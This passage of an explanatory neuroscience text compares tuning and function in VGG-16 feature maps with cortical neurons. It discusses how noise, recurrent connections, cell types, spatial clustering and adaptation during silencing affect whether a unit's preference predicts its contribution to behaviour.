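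### Carrying results from networks to brains

Some conclusions from artificial networks apply to brains because they depend only on how a readout combines signals. In both, shared variation can make the influence of a neuron or unit differ from its preference, and redundancy can hide its contribution. Function can also change with the task, as Purushothaman and Bradley's study of fine judgements and the different tests of LIP illustrate.

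There is no good reason to expect the mismatch to be the same size in visual cortex as in VGG-16, where the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5. Lindsay and Miller themselves note that such networks lack, among other things, noise, recurrent connections and distinct cell types.

Noise could make tuning a better guide to function in the brain than in a network. VGG-16 gives the same response each time it processes the same image, while a neuron does not. (Lindsay and Miller note that showing one photograph overlaid with many others also produces variable responses, which they regard as a form of highly structured noise.) In the example with weights of 0.6 and −0.3, suppose that each unit also has private noise with the same variance as its nuisance. The correlation between the units then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the best weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.1. The second unit's weight is now positive,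 which agrees with its tuning. Private noise therefore makes it more useful to add up similarly tuned neurons and less useful to subtract them. The size of this effect depends on how much of the noise neurons share.

Recurrent connections make tuning a less reliable guide to a neuron's function. Signals in VGG-16 run only forwards, so the network's answer cannot affect a feature map's response to an image. In cortex, a neuron's response can also reflect the animal's choice, and the tuning curves from VIP show how this choice signal can obscure what the neuron responds to. Measuring tuning while the animal only looks at the stimulus reduces the problem, although Zaidel and colleagues could not rule out choice signals even then in trained animals. Recurrence also complicates interventions, because changing activity in one area can affect other areas, which can in turn affect the first.

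A neuron's cell type can also create a mismatch between its preference and its function, which doesn't happen in standard networks. A feature map in VGG-16 can raise the activity of some maps in the next layer and lower that of others, whereas most cortical neurons either excite the cells they contact or inhibit them. An inhibitory neuron that prefers faces will suppress its targets when a face appears. Whether this helps or hinders face recognition depends on what those targets do.

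The clustering of neurons with similar tuning affects what experimenters can learn more than it affects how the neurons work. In MT and the face patches, similar neurons lie together, so a crude tool can target a functional group. Where neighbouring neurons have unrelated preferences, current from an electrode would activate a mixture, and the tuning measured at the electrode tip would predict the effect poorly. The feature maps of VGG-16 are not arranged in space relative to one another, so there is no equivalent of an electrode reaching a group of maps with similar tuning.

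Treating ablation and silencing as the same test is risky because an animal can adapt during the experiment. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys had mostly adapted within 500 trials. By contrast, a network that has lost a unit keeps all its other weights, so it makes the same errors on the thousandth image as it would have if that image had come first. If silencing a brain area does no harm, the animal may have been able to manage without it from the start, or may have learned to during the experiment. Only the first explanation is possible for a network that isn't retrained. Miao and Dobs's retrained network, which recovered its ability to identify faces while its face units stayed silent, is therefore a closer parallel to the monkeys than an ordinary ablated network.

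To test whether single neurons resemble the feature maps of VGG-16, experimenters would have to change the activity of individual cells with known tuning and compare the effects on the animal's decisions. Lindsay and Miller call for more precisely targeted stimulation, combined with better ways to trace what drives the stimulated neurons and which neurons they drive. The effect of one cell among thousands would probably be tiny, so experimenters would need very many trials and would have to detect the effect before the rest of the brain adjusted to it.
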